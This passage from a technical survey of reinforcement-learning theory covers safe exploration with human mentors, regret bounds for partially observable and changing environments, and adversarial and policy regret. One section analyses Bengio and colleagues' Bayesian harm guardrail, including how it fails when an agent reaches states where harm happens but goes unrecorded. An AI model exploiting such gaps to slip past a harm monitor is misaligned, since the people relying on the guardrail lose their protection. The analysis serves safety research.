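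### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The methods described so far need a prior that gives some weight to the truth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this requirement with the assumption that the mentor's advice for one situation works almost as well in similar situations. At each step, the agent receives a list of numbers x describing its situation. If it takes the mentor's action for a different situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

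The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. Its regret is the mentor's score in the same situations minus its own. Averaging the chances instead would understate the danger, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has an average loss of only 0.001 but a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps grows.

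They prove that this is impossible in general, even when similar situations have similar answers. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into T equal cells, and an independent coin flip decides whether the mentor's action in each cell is "left" or "right". The agent faces the midpoint of each cell once. The answer in one cell gives no information about the others, so an agent that seldom asks guesses wrong about half the time. The similarity assumption allows each wrong guess to carry a risk of L/(2T), so T/2 wrong guesses leave the agent a survival chance of about e^(−L/4), which is 0.7% when L = 20. A mentor who takes no risks always survives.

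The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class that the designer knows in advance. Plaut and colleagues give two sufficient conditions:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which means there is a limit to how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner.
- The class has finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many situations it can label in every possible way, and the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any small region.

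Suppose the mentor goes left below some threshold and right above it. An adversary can keep choosing situations in the gap between the highest known "left" and the lowest known "right", so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But if situations are drawn uniformly at random, the gap shrinks quickly. An agent that asks whenever it lands in the gap makes no mistakes. On average, it asks at most about 29 times in a million steps.

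Plaut and colleagues conclude that, for the forms of learnability in their two conditions, any policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable when that risk is present, provided the agent can ask for help. Their benchmark is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent and the mentor in the situations the agent actually faces. If the agent drives onto an icy road that the mentor would have avoided, its regret includes only how much worse than the mentor it drives on the ice.

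### Starting from what is known to be safe

Kosoy has also suggested starting the agent with a set of actions known to be safe and letting it use them to discover others. She hasn't proved a bound for this. She expects that an agent with a rich prior could identify new safe actions only approximately.

Kosoy had earlier suggested a kind of environment where this could work. The agent first runs a simple policy that rarely falls into traps, then uses what it learns to run a more powerful policy that would have been dangerous before, and so on. If the first policy has a one-in-a-million risk of falling into a trap at each step, 10,000 steps of learning carry a total risk of about 1%. But she points out that this condition means little without limits on the starting policy, because any learnable class satisfies it if the learning algorithm itself can be the starting policy.

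Cohen and colleagues list some similar earlier methods, such as taking only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state.

### What the human has to provide

| Approach | What the human provides | What the designer assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Kosoy) | Actions that never enter a trap and are sometimes optimal | A finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth | Average regret goes to zero, with a rate |
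| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Any policy that is safe enough to explore with | Priors that give the truth positive weight | Matches the mentor eventually, with no rate |
| Pessimism, with the simple rule above | A policy to fall back on | A lower limit on the truth's prior weight | Probably never worse than the mentor |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Actions that also work in similar situations | A simple class that contains the mentor's policy | Total extra risk goes to zero |
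| Growing a safe set | Some actions known to be safe | Safe actions reveal other safe actions | None proved |

Only delegation guarantees that the agent approaches the best possible performance, but it also requires the most from the human adviser, who has to be safe in every state, including states no human has ever been in. With the other mentors, if the human is careless, the agent can be about as careless and still meet its guarantee.

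These mentors don't need to be able to explain which actions are dangerous. Other designs rely on a human to veto risky actions, which interferes less with a successful agent. But Cohen and colleagues argue that a human may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if an agent proposes that sequence. The mentors must all be available when the agent asks, which is hard for someone supervising a car at high speed.

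### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail needs a definition of harm instead of a mentor. The true probability of harm is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it that we could calculate from a Bayesian posterior over theories of the world.

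Averaging over the posterior isn't cautious enough, because the true theory may be in the minority. Their proposal is to find the theory with the largest value of

(posterior probability of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory),

and use that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and put the probability of harm at 1%, 50% and 90%. The products are 0.009, 0.04 and 0.018, so the bound is 50%, compared with a posterior average of 6.7%.

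In this example the bound is too low if the 2% theory is true. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop if the observations are independent draws from the true theory, there are countably many distinct theories, and the prior gives the true theory positive weight. Under these conditions the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability and keeps it. From then on, a less probable theory can have the larger product only if it assigns harm a higher probability, so the bound is never below the true probability of harm. This holds with probability 1 in the true environment, which makes it a frequentist result about a Bayesian calculation. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so we can't tell whether the bound is valid yet.

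The guardrail's bound can fail without the condition on the prior. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. After 100 flips, an ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails makes the agent 99.98% sure of the 70% theory. If tails means harm, the bound is then 30%, while the true probability is 50%. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior in an example of this kind swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely often, so the bound will keep returning to a value that is too low, however much data the agent collects.

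The posterior may also never concentrate on the truth if observations aren't independent, and an agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for this case. One follows directly from Ville's inequality. The true theory probably keeps a weight of at least δw, and when it does, the highest probability of harm among all theories with at least that weight is a valid bound. With w = 1% and δ = 5%, all three theories in the example qualify, and the bound is 90%. A larger δ can lower the bound but makes it more likely to be wrong.

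A valid bound on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. A guardrail that accepts a 0.1% chance of harm per action allows a 63% chance of harm over 1,000 actions. A guardrail can also fail if it defines harm as what its records show. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that could reach unusual states where harm occurs but isn't recorded. A low predicted probability of recorded harm would offer no protection against that agent.

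## What can be guaranteed when the agent sees only part of the situation?

Unrecorded harm is an example of hidden state in a POMDP. The regret bounds for MDPs don't carry over to POMDPs, because algorithms such as UCRL2 count how often each action leads from one state to another, and an agent can't count transitions between states it can't see.

The agent can replace the hidden state with a belief, which gives each state a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. If it knows the POMDP, it updates the belief b after taking action a and observing o:

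new b(s) is proportional to P(o | s) · Σ b(s′) · P(s | s′, a), with the sum over all previous states s′.

Suppose the commuter thinks there is a 10% chance that drivers are on strike today. A strike ends overnight with probability 20%, and a new one starts with probability 2%. No bus comes within ten minutes on 90% of strike days and 20% of other days. If no bus comes within ten minutes tomorrow, the probability of a strike rises to about 33%, and if the same happens the next day, it rises to about 63%.

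The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) traces this idea to work by Karl Åström in 1965 and by Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik in 1973. But there can be very many beliefs, which is a problem. With two actions and two possible observations, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, and each can lead to a different belief.

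### Planning with full knowledge

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the optimal policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that finding a policy that scores within a fixed distance of the optimum is also PSPACE-hard. Under standard conjectures, some optimal policies are too long to write down in polynomial space.

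Policies that look only at the latest observation are short, but they can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and finding the best of them is still NP-hard. With an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given score. (It can still approximate the best score, because distant rewards carry so little weight.)

The clause puzzle from the last section is a known POMDP of this kind, with the true clause as its hidden state.

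### A hidden combination lock

Learning an unknown POMDP is a separate difficulty that remains even with unlimited computing power. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, a combination lock that gives no feedback.

Suppose each episode has 21 steps. The lock starts in a good state. At each of the first 20 steps, one of two actions keeps it good and the other turns it bad for the rest of the episode. The good and bad states look identical until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock is still good.

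There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, and a failed episode rules out only one. An agent that never repeats a guess therefore needs about 524,000 episodes on average. With A actions and H steps, this number grows like A^(H−1). If the agent could see the state, it would fail at most 20 times, because each failure would reveal the right action at one step. The agent in the password game could see its state, but there were two million of them, whereas this lock has only two per step.

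Planning for a known lock is trivial because the planner already knows the combination. An agent in an unknown POMDP generally faces the difficulties of both learning and planning. Many learning theorems set aside the difficulty of planning by assuming an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves the planning problem and whose computation is not counted.

### Learning in the limit

Some guarantees are possible even when part of the state is hidden. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour showed in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (2005) that an agent can get the optimal average reward in the limit, with probability 1, in any finite connected POMDP, even if it learns from a single run without resets. A POMDP is connected if, from every state, some policy has a positive probability of reaching every other state.

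Without resets, the agent can't easily compare two policies, because it may have tried them from different hidden states. The solution is a homing strategy, a stretch of random actions that makes the probabilities of the hidden states almost independent of where the agent started. Suppose one stretch brings the beliefs from any two starting points within a distance of 1/2. Ten stretches then bring them within about 0.001. (The strategy sometimes pauses its schedule at random, since otherwise an environment that alternates between two states would never lose track of its starting point.)

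In phase t of the algorithm, the agent tries every policy that uses only the last t observations, running each one for t steps and homing after each run. It then follows the best of these policies for a long time, still homing every t steps. The share of time it spends homing falls roughly as (log t)/t, so the lost reward eventually becomes negligible.

This is a very slow way to learn, because with two actions and two observations, more than four billion policies use only the last five observations. Even-Dar and colleagues also give a faster algorithm with an explicit rate that doesn't depend directly on the number of hidden states. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the time the optimal policy takes to get close to its long-run average. In their analysis, phase t of the faster algorithm needs on the order of (number of actions × number of observations)^(4t) exploratory runs,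 which is about 10²⁴ for two actions, two observations and t = 10.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the corresponding result for discounted rewards without proof: any class of finite POMDPs is learnable if, in each of them, the agent can get from every state to every other with probability 1. This condition is equivalent to connectedness, because an agent that acts at random in a connected POMDP eventually reaches every state. If the class is countable, the earlier theorem implies that Bayes-optimal policies can learn it too.

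### Observations that reveal enough

The lock is hard because its observations carry no information until the end. Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough for learning if observations always reveal something about the state.

The observation probabilities at each step form a matrix with one column per state. Multiplying this matrix by a belief gives the probabilities of the next observation. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if, at every step, multiplying the matrix by any vector gives a vector at least α times as long. Different beliefs then always give different observation probabilities, and α limits how similar those probabilities can be.

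Suppose there are two states and a sensor that reports the right one with probability p. Then α is 2p − 1 for any p above 1/2. A sensor that is right 90% of the time has α = 0.8, one that is right 55% of the time has α = 0.1, and one that is right 50% of the time has α = 0, like the lock.

α can be 0 even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose one state always shows red, another always shows blue, and a third shows either colour with equal probability. An agent certain of the third state expects red and blue with the same probabilities as an agent evenly split between the first two, so α is 0.

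The algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE), extends optimism to hidden states. It keeps every α-weakly revealing POMDP that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it picks the POMDP in this set with the highest achievable reward and follows its optimal policy. With high probability, regret over k episodes is at most √k times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, 1/α and log k. This is a frequentist guarantee, and its growth in k is the best possible. An earlier algorithm by Chi Jin and colleagues had regret of order k^(2/3) under the same condition.

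The dependence on α is partly unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct POMDPs with only a few states and observations that turn into the lock as the sensor gets worse. In these POMDPs, any algorithm needs a number of episodes on the order of the smaller of 1/(αH) and A^(H−1).

If there are more states than observations, no single observation can distinguish all beliefs. In that case, Liu and colleagues apply the same condition to sequences of m observations and the actions between them. Their algorithm follows its optimistic policy for part of each episode, then acts at random to find out where that policy led. The number of episodes it needs now grows polynomially with Aᵐ, and some POMDPs need about A^(m−1). The lock satisfies the condition on sequences if m is the episode length.

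These theorems bound only the amount of data the agent needs. The designer must still know α and the number of hidden states, and the agent must search a huge set of POMDPs for the most optimistic one. A simple version of the search takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO, where H is the number of steps and S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations. With ten steps, five states, two actions and five observations, that is about e⁷⁵⁰ operations, ignoring constants.

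### Short memories

To reduce the computing time, Golowich and colleagues use a similar condition. A POMDP is γ-observable if

|difference in predicted observations| ≥ γ · |difference in beliefs| for any two beliefs,

where each difference is a sum of absolute differences in probability. (This γ is not a discount factor.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. As Liu and colleagues show, γ is at least α/√S and at most 4α√O, so a POMDP that satisfies one condition satisfies the other with a different constant.

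Observability lets the agent forget the distant past. If it replaces its belief with a uniform one, then after t more steps the expected distance between its new belief and the correct one is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S. With 20 states and γ = 1/2, this bound falls below 0.01 within 118 steps. A planner can therefore treat the last L actions and observations as the state of an ordinary MDP, and L needs to grow only logarithmically with the problem size.

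The planning time is at most

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where ε is the permitted loss and C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, for example, n^(ln n) is about 5 × 10²⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Golowich and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. They also prove that planning can be far harder if only pairs of states, rather than all beliefs, must look different.

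Quasi-polynomial time can still be impractical. With 20 observations and two actions, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ possible memories of 118 steps. A shorter memory might be enough in practice, since the theorem covers the worst case.

That result assumes the planner knows the POMDP. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends it to an agent that has to learn the POMDP. The agent must explore every hidden state it can reach, without being able to tell which ones it has visited. It finds a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined, with weights between −2 and 2, to give those of any other policy. Because different state probabilities give different observation probabilities, the same weights also reproduce the state probabilities. So if some policy often reaches a hidden state, at least one policy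 in the set must also reach it fairly often.

At first the agent has to choose this set with an inaccurate model, so it may miss some states. It repeats the process, and each round either shows that the exploration is sufficient or reaches a state at a step where the agent had previously missed it, so about HS rounds are enough. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are quasi-polynomial. Golowich and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could need only polynomially many episodes while keeping the computing time quasi-polynomial.

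*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) gives sharper results when the state is nearly visible. It considers POMDPs whose observations would identify the state exactly if not for noise of size δ. An agent that remembers L steps can learn a policy whose loss is at most (8δ)^(L/3) times a polynomial in the problem size. If δ is 0.001, each extra step of memory divides this bound by five. However, the bound on data and computing time grows exponentially with L, and the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss when δ is 1/8 or more.

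Learning in general partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) is still intractable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that research on sample complexity has focused on special cases where observations are informative enough to recover a compact state. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses weakly revealing POMDPs as its example of a tractable class.

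### Hidden types and hidden counters

In a latent MDP, the environment draws one of M MDPs at random at the start of each episode. The agent sees the current state but not which MDP it is in. A health app that serves a new kind of user each week is an example. A latent MDP differs from a prior over one unknown MDP because what the agent learns about this week's user may not apply to the next.

Learning latent MDPs also takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case, as Liu and colleagues note in summarizing work by Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues. Learning is easier if the agent finds out at the end of each episode which MDP it was in. Kwon and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that doesn't need this information when there are two MDPs that differ only in their rewards. Planning is manageable in that case because a single number, the probability that the agent is in the first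 MDP, describes its uncertainty. Latent MDPs needn't be weakly revealing, so the two kinds of result cover different problems.

Ronca and De Giacomo study regular decision processes, environments with a hidden state that the agent could work out exactly. The probabilities of the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the current state of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates after each action and observation. For example, a bus card might give a free ride after every ten paid ones without displaying the count. Once the agent knows the automaton, it can keep count itself and plan as in an MDP.

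Finding the automaton can still be hard. The combination lock is a regular decision process, because the agent's actions determine whether the lock is good or bad. Ronca and De Giacomo's assumption about random actions excludes locks with long combinations, just as it excludes long passwords.

### Comparing the agent with what it can remember

All these results compare the agent with a policy that makes the best possible use of the full history. A real agent can't store a history that keeps growing. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent with S possible memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them, such as keeping the last few video frames. The environment can be arbitrarily complex and needn't have a finite number of states.

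The agent uses an optimistic form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each memory state. It plans further ahead as it gets older, over roughly t^(1/5) steps at age t, which is about 16 steps after a million. Its regret against the best policy of any kind satisfies

Regret ≤ (120 · √(SA · log(2T²)) + 5τ) · T^(4/5) + 4ΔT + smaller terms.

Two quantities in this bound need explaining:

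- τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the memory state. From any history, that policy's average reward over n steps must be within τ/n of its long-run average.
- Δ is the distortion, or how much the memory leaves out. It is the largest difference in the best achievable future reward between two histories that leave the agent in the same memory state, when it takes the same action. It covers all planning horizons of τ or longer.

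If Δ is zero, average regret goes to zero no matter how many hidden states there are. If Δ is positive, the agent can lose up to 4Δ per step forever. Dong and colleagues give examples where even the best policy with this memory loses at least Δ per step.

The bound is useful only when distortion is very small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound becomes trivial once the distortion Δ reaches 1/4 of the maximum reward for one step. Distortion is measured in total future reward, not average reward per step, so even a minor omission could push it past this limit.

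Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a service station that charges customers $1 each. Fast service costs the station $0.50 per step, while slow service is free but takes two steps on average. New customers become rare if any of the last dozen had to wait, so slow service earns only about $0.09 per step, while always serving quickly earns $0.50. Their agent remembers only whether a customer is present. In simulations it eventually did better than slow service, but two simpler agents never switched to fast service, partly because occasional fast service doesn't bring customers back.

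However, the theorem doesn't explain this success. After a slow service, restoring the reputation requires serving a dozen quick customers, which takes about 120 steps and loses around $50 in profit. The agent's memory is the same whether the reputation is good or bad, so the distortion is far too large for the bound to be useful. The simulated agent also used planning schedules that Dong and colleagues had tuned, and it took much longer to improve with the schedules from the theorem.

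The guarantee also doesn't cover environments with traps, because the averaging time has to hold from every history, including those the agent's own mistakes produce. In the two-door example, no policy has a finite averaging time, because none can earn any reward from behind the wrong door.

Even without distortion, the constants are large. With 20 memory states, ten actions and an averaging time of 30, the bound becomes informative after about 10²¹ steps, while the bound for UCRL2 takes about 10¹¹ in an MDP with as many states and actions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds rarely predict actual performance, and suspect that a better algorithm could improve on T^(4/5).

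### What a prior adds

An agent that knows the POMDP should update its belief by Bayes' rule whether its designer wants a frequentist or a Bayesian guarantee, because the probabilities in the update are part of the environment. A prior matters when the agent doesn't know the POMDP. A Bayes-optimal agent then treats the unknown rules as an extra, unchanging part of the hidden state, so learning becomes planning in one larger POMDP.

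But the larger POMDP is usually harder to plan for. Its hidden state combines the rules with the original state, so it typically has many more hidden states than observations. In that case, it can't be γ-observable, even if each of the possible POMDPs is, so the quasi-polynomial planner doesn't apply.

Averaging over a prior doesn't make the lock easier to learn either. The agent still has to search for the combination, as it would for a random password, unless the prior makes some combinations much more likely than others.

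Posterior sampling avoids planning for all possible POMDPs at once. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar use it for an agent that knows how observations depend on the state but not how the state changes, and in one case they prove regret of order log T. The proofs require either that the possible models are easy enough to tell apart or that the agent succeeds in estimating its beliefs and the transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues object that these assumptions remove much of the difficulty.

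Those estimates are hard to compute exactly. In an MDP, the agent can update its posterior by counting transitions. With hidden states, a direct calculation has to consider every path the state might have taken, about a million for two states and 20 steps. An approximate belief takes less computation, but its errors could build up until the agent loses track of the state. In 2005, Even-Dar and colleagues knew of no general proof that this wouldn't happen. Their homing strategy avoids the problem by making the agent's starting point irrelevant. Golowich and colleagues showed that in γ-observable POMDPs, an error in the initial belief fades exponentially if the agent's model is correct.

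## What can be guaranteed when the environment changes or reacts to the agent?

In an MDP or a POMDP, the state changes, but the rules for how it changes stay the same. In real environments, the rules often change too. A bus route can get slower over the years, and a bus company may cut a service because too few people wait for it.

The definition of an environment already allows for change and reaction, since an environment's rule can depend on how many steps have passed and on what the agent has done. But the hypothesis class then becomes too large. Suppose exactly one of two roads is open each day, and the class contains every possible sequence of openings. The best policy for the true sequence always takes the open road. If the sequence is random, any agent takes the wrong road on half the days on average. Theorists therefore limit how much the environment can change, or compare the agent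 with something weaker than the best policy.

### Choosing a benchmark

For bandits, the usual choices are:

- Static regret compares the agent with the single action that would have earned the most over the whole run, given the rewards that each action offered at each step.
- Dynamic regret compares it with taking the best action at every step.
- Policy regret compares it with what a single action would have earned if the agent had taken it from the start, including any effect on how the environment behaved.

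If the open road alternates daily, an agent that always takes the same road has almost no static regret, because either road is open half the time. Its dynamic regret is T/2. Low static regret is therefore a weak guarantee in a changing environment, but when changes can be arbitrary it is often the strongest we can get. Dynamic regret is a reasonable standard when the environment changes slowly enough for the agent to follow. Neither measure is suitable if the agent's own actions cause the changes.

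### Restarting under drift

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit drift with a variation budget V. At each step, take the largest change in any arm's average reward. These changes must add up to at most V over the whole run. The budget allows slow drift, sudden jumps or a mixture. For K arms, the lowest worst-case dynamic regret is then of order

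(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K.

Their algorithm divides the run into batches of Δ steps and starts again from nothing in each batch, using a method with low static regret. Its dynamic regret has two parts:

1. In each batch, static regret is of order √(ΔK log K). There are T/Δ batches, so this part totals about T · √(K log K / Δ).
2. The best single arm for a batch may not be the best at every step. But if the averages change by at most v during the batch, that arm is never more than 2v below the best arm. Otherwise the other arm would have been ahead throughout the batch and would have been the better single choice. This part therefore totals at most 2VΔ.

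Longer batches reduce the first part because the agent learns from more data. They also increase the second part because the data go out of date. The two balance when Δ is about (K log K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3). With two arms, a budget of 3 and a million steps, the agent restarts about every 5,400 steps, and the bound, including its constants, is about 75,000, or 0.075 per step.

The lower bound comes from an environment that is also divided into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by ε, where ε is just too small for the agent to find that arm before the batch ends. The example has about 165 batches of 6,000 steps each, with ε around 0.018. What the agent learns in one batch doesn't help it in the next, so it loses about ε on a large share of its steps.

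A few large jumps are easier to handle than many small changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* reviews algorithms with regret of order √(ST), up to logarithms, where S counts only changes in which arm is best. If we ignore constants and logarithms but include the number of arms, regret in the example is about 2,400 with three full-sized jumps and about 18,000 when the same budget is spread over many small changes.

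If V grows in proportion to T, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the lower bound has the same form as the upper bound and also grows in proportion to T. For example, if the arms' averages can move by 0.001 at every step, V is 0.001T and the formula for two arms gives regret of about 0.13T, though the constant is uncertain. When V grows like T^β with β below 1, regret is of order T^((2+β)/3), so average regret does go to zero, though slowly if β is close to 1.

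In simulations with two arms and up to 40,000 steps, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew like T^0.70 for a fixed budget, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When the budget grew like √T, the exponent was 0.92 rather than the predicted 0.83, so runs of this length may be too short for the theory to be accurate.

Restarting is a crude way to forget old data. An agent can also use only its most recent observations or give older ones less weight. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) combines each of these three methods with upper confidence bounds and proves that all achieve the best possible order of regret.

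### Drifting MDPs and unknown budgets

Restarts also work in MDPs. In the paper that introduced UCRL2, Auer and colleagues showed that if the MDP changes at most ℓ times and UCRL2 restarts on a suitable schedule, its regret against the best policy for the current MDP is of order ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · DS√A, up to logarithmic factors.

Gradual drift causes an extra problem in MDPs because a model that combines data from different periods may describe an MDP that never existed, in which moving between some states takes much longer than it ever did. Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu addressed this in 2020 by using only recent data and widening the confidence sets for the transition probabilities. The wider sets include MDPs in which the agent can still move between states quickly. Their regret bound is of order T^(3/4) for a fixed budget.

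The designer of a restart schedule needs to know roughly how much change to expect. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo removed this requirement for many problems, including bandits and episodic MDPs. Their method runs copies of a standard optimistic algorithm for different lengths of time. If a newer copy collects more reward than an older copy's upper estimate, or rewards fall well below the algorithm's predictions, the environment has probably changed and the method restarts. Its regret is on the order of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where L is the number of periods without change, and neither L nor V has to be known in advance.

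More recent work accounts for how noisy the rewards are, since an agent can detect a change faster when noise is lower. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) characterises the best achievable regret when the designer supplies the relevant budgets in advance. The general case with low noise and unknown budgets remains open.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change without limit from round to round. An opponent who knows the agent's algorithm fixes all the rewards in advance, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. If the agent is deterministic, the opponent can predict each action, as in the earlier proof about computable policies, and give the chosen arm reward 0 and every other arm reward 1. Over T rounds with K arms, the agent earns nothing, while the arm it pulled least would have earned at least T(1 − 1/K).

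Exp3, the standard algorithm for this problem, randomises its choices. It keeps a weight for each arm and repeats these steps:

1. Pull an arm at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, after mixing in a small probability of choosing uniformly.
2. Divide the reward by the probability of having pulled that arm. Count every other arm's reward as 0.
3. Increase the pulled arm's weight exponentially in this estimate.

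The division corrects for arms that the agent rarely pulls. If an arm gives a reward of 0.7 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 7 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.7. Over T steps, Exp3's expected static regret is at most about 2.6 · √(KT log K). This is close to the √(KT) rate for bandits with fixed odds, so an agent that only has to match the best single arm loses little by not assuming that the odds stay fixed.

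The bound holds only on average over the agent's random choices. According to *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, Exp3 can have linear regret with constant probability, so a high-probability bound requires a modified algorithm.

### Dynamics chosen by an adversary

Guarantees are also possible in an episodic MDP whose rewards change arbitrarily, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. An agent that knows those probabilities can calculate how often each policy visits each state, so a reward it sees in one state helps it evaluate every policy that goes there. Several algorithms have regret of order √T over T episodes against the best fixed policy in hindsight.

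If the opponent can also change the transition probabilities, learning may take exponentially many episodes. For example, suppose the combination lock from the previous section now has a red or blue light that shows whether the lock is still good. If red always means good, the agent sees the state and learns the combination quickly. But suppose the opponent flips a coin for each step of each episode to decide which colour means good. Every episode is still an MDP whose state the agent sees, but the agent can no longer learn anything from the colours. It has to guess whole combinations, while the best fixed policy ignores the lights and opens the lock every time.

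Yi Tian and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret that is exponential in the episode length for a related problem, where an agent plays against an opponent whose moves it can't see. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* explains more generally why such problems can be hard. An opponent who draws a new environment at random each episode effectively creates a mixture of environments. A mixture of MDPs is a latent MDP, which can be far harder to learn than a single MDP, whereas a mixture of bandits is still a bandit.

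The same work proves, under technical conditions, that sublinear regret of order T^(1−c), for some c > 0, is possible exactly when the decision-estimation coefficient of the class with all its mixtures shrinks like a power of 1/γ. For finite MDPs, adding the mixtures can make the coefficient exponentially larger.

The results for drifting MDPs are consistent with this lower bound, because an opponent who changes the meaning of the colours in every episode uses a budget proportional to T. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* avoids the bound by using a weaker benchmark, the reward an agent could secure against the worst behaviour its model allows.

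### Environments that react

Suppose the agent repeatedly plays a game with a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. In each round, the agent earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if only the partner cooperates, and 0 if only the agent cooperates.

An agent that always defects earns 0.2 per round after the first. Its static regret is zero, because its partner was defecting in all those rounds and cooperating would have earned 0. But an agent that cooperated from the start would have earned 0.6 per round, so the defector's policy regret is about 0.4T.

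Static regret compares the agent's actions with alternatives it could have taken, but assumes the environment would still have reacted to the actions it actually took. This is impossible if the environment reacts to what the agent does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret to deal with this problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They point out that an algorithm can even lower its static regret by provoking the environment into making every action equally bad.

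Low policy regret does not imply low static regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines how the two are related, and the partner who copies moves provides a counterexample. An agent that always cooperates with this partner earns as much as any fixed action could, so it has no policy regret. Its static regret is 0.4T, because defecting would have earned 1 in each round if the partner had kept cooperating. No policy can keep both kinds of regret sublinear against this partner, so the designer has to choose between them.

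No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment that reacts to the agent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that picks an action a and sets every reward after the first step to 0 if the agent's first action was a, and to 1 otherwise. If the agent chooses a first with probability p, its expected policy regret is p(T − 1). At least one of the K actions has p ≥ 1/K, so the adversary can pick an action that makes this regret linear in T. This is the two-door problem again, and static regret does not count the loss because nothing the agent does after the first step changes its rewards.

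The result changes if the environment reacts only to the agent's current action and its last m actions. Arora and colleagues then convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The agent repeats each chosen action for τ steps and gives the algorithm only the average reward. At most the first m steps of each block still depend on earlier actions. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

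τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For Exp3, the best block length grows like T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order (m + 1) · (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Over a million steps, with two actions and a memory of one step, the agent uses blocks of about 47 steps and the bound is about 43,000. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the theorem applies only when blocks are longer than m.

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether T^(2/3) could be improved. In 2014, Ofer Dekel, Jian Ding, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres proved that it can't, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the environment's only reaction is to increase the agent's loss each time it switches actions.

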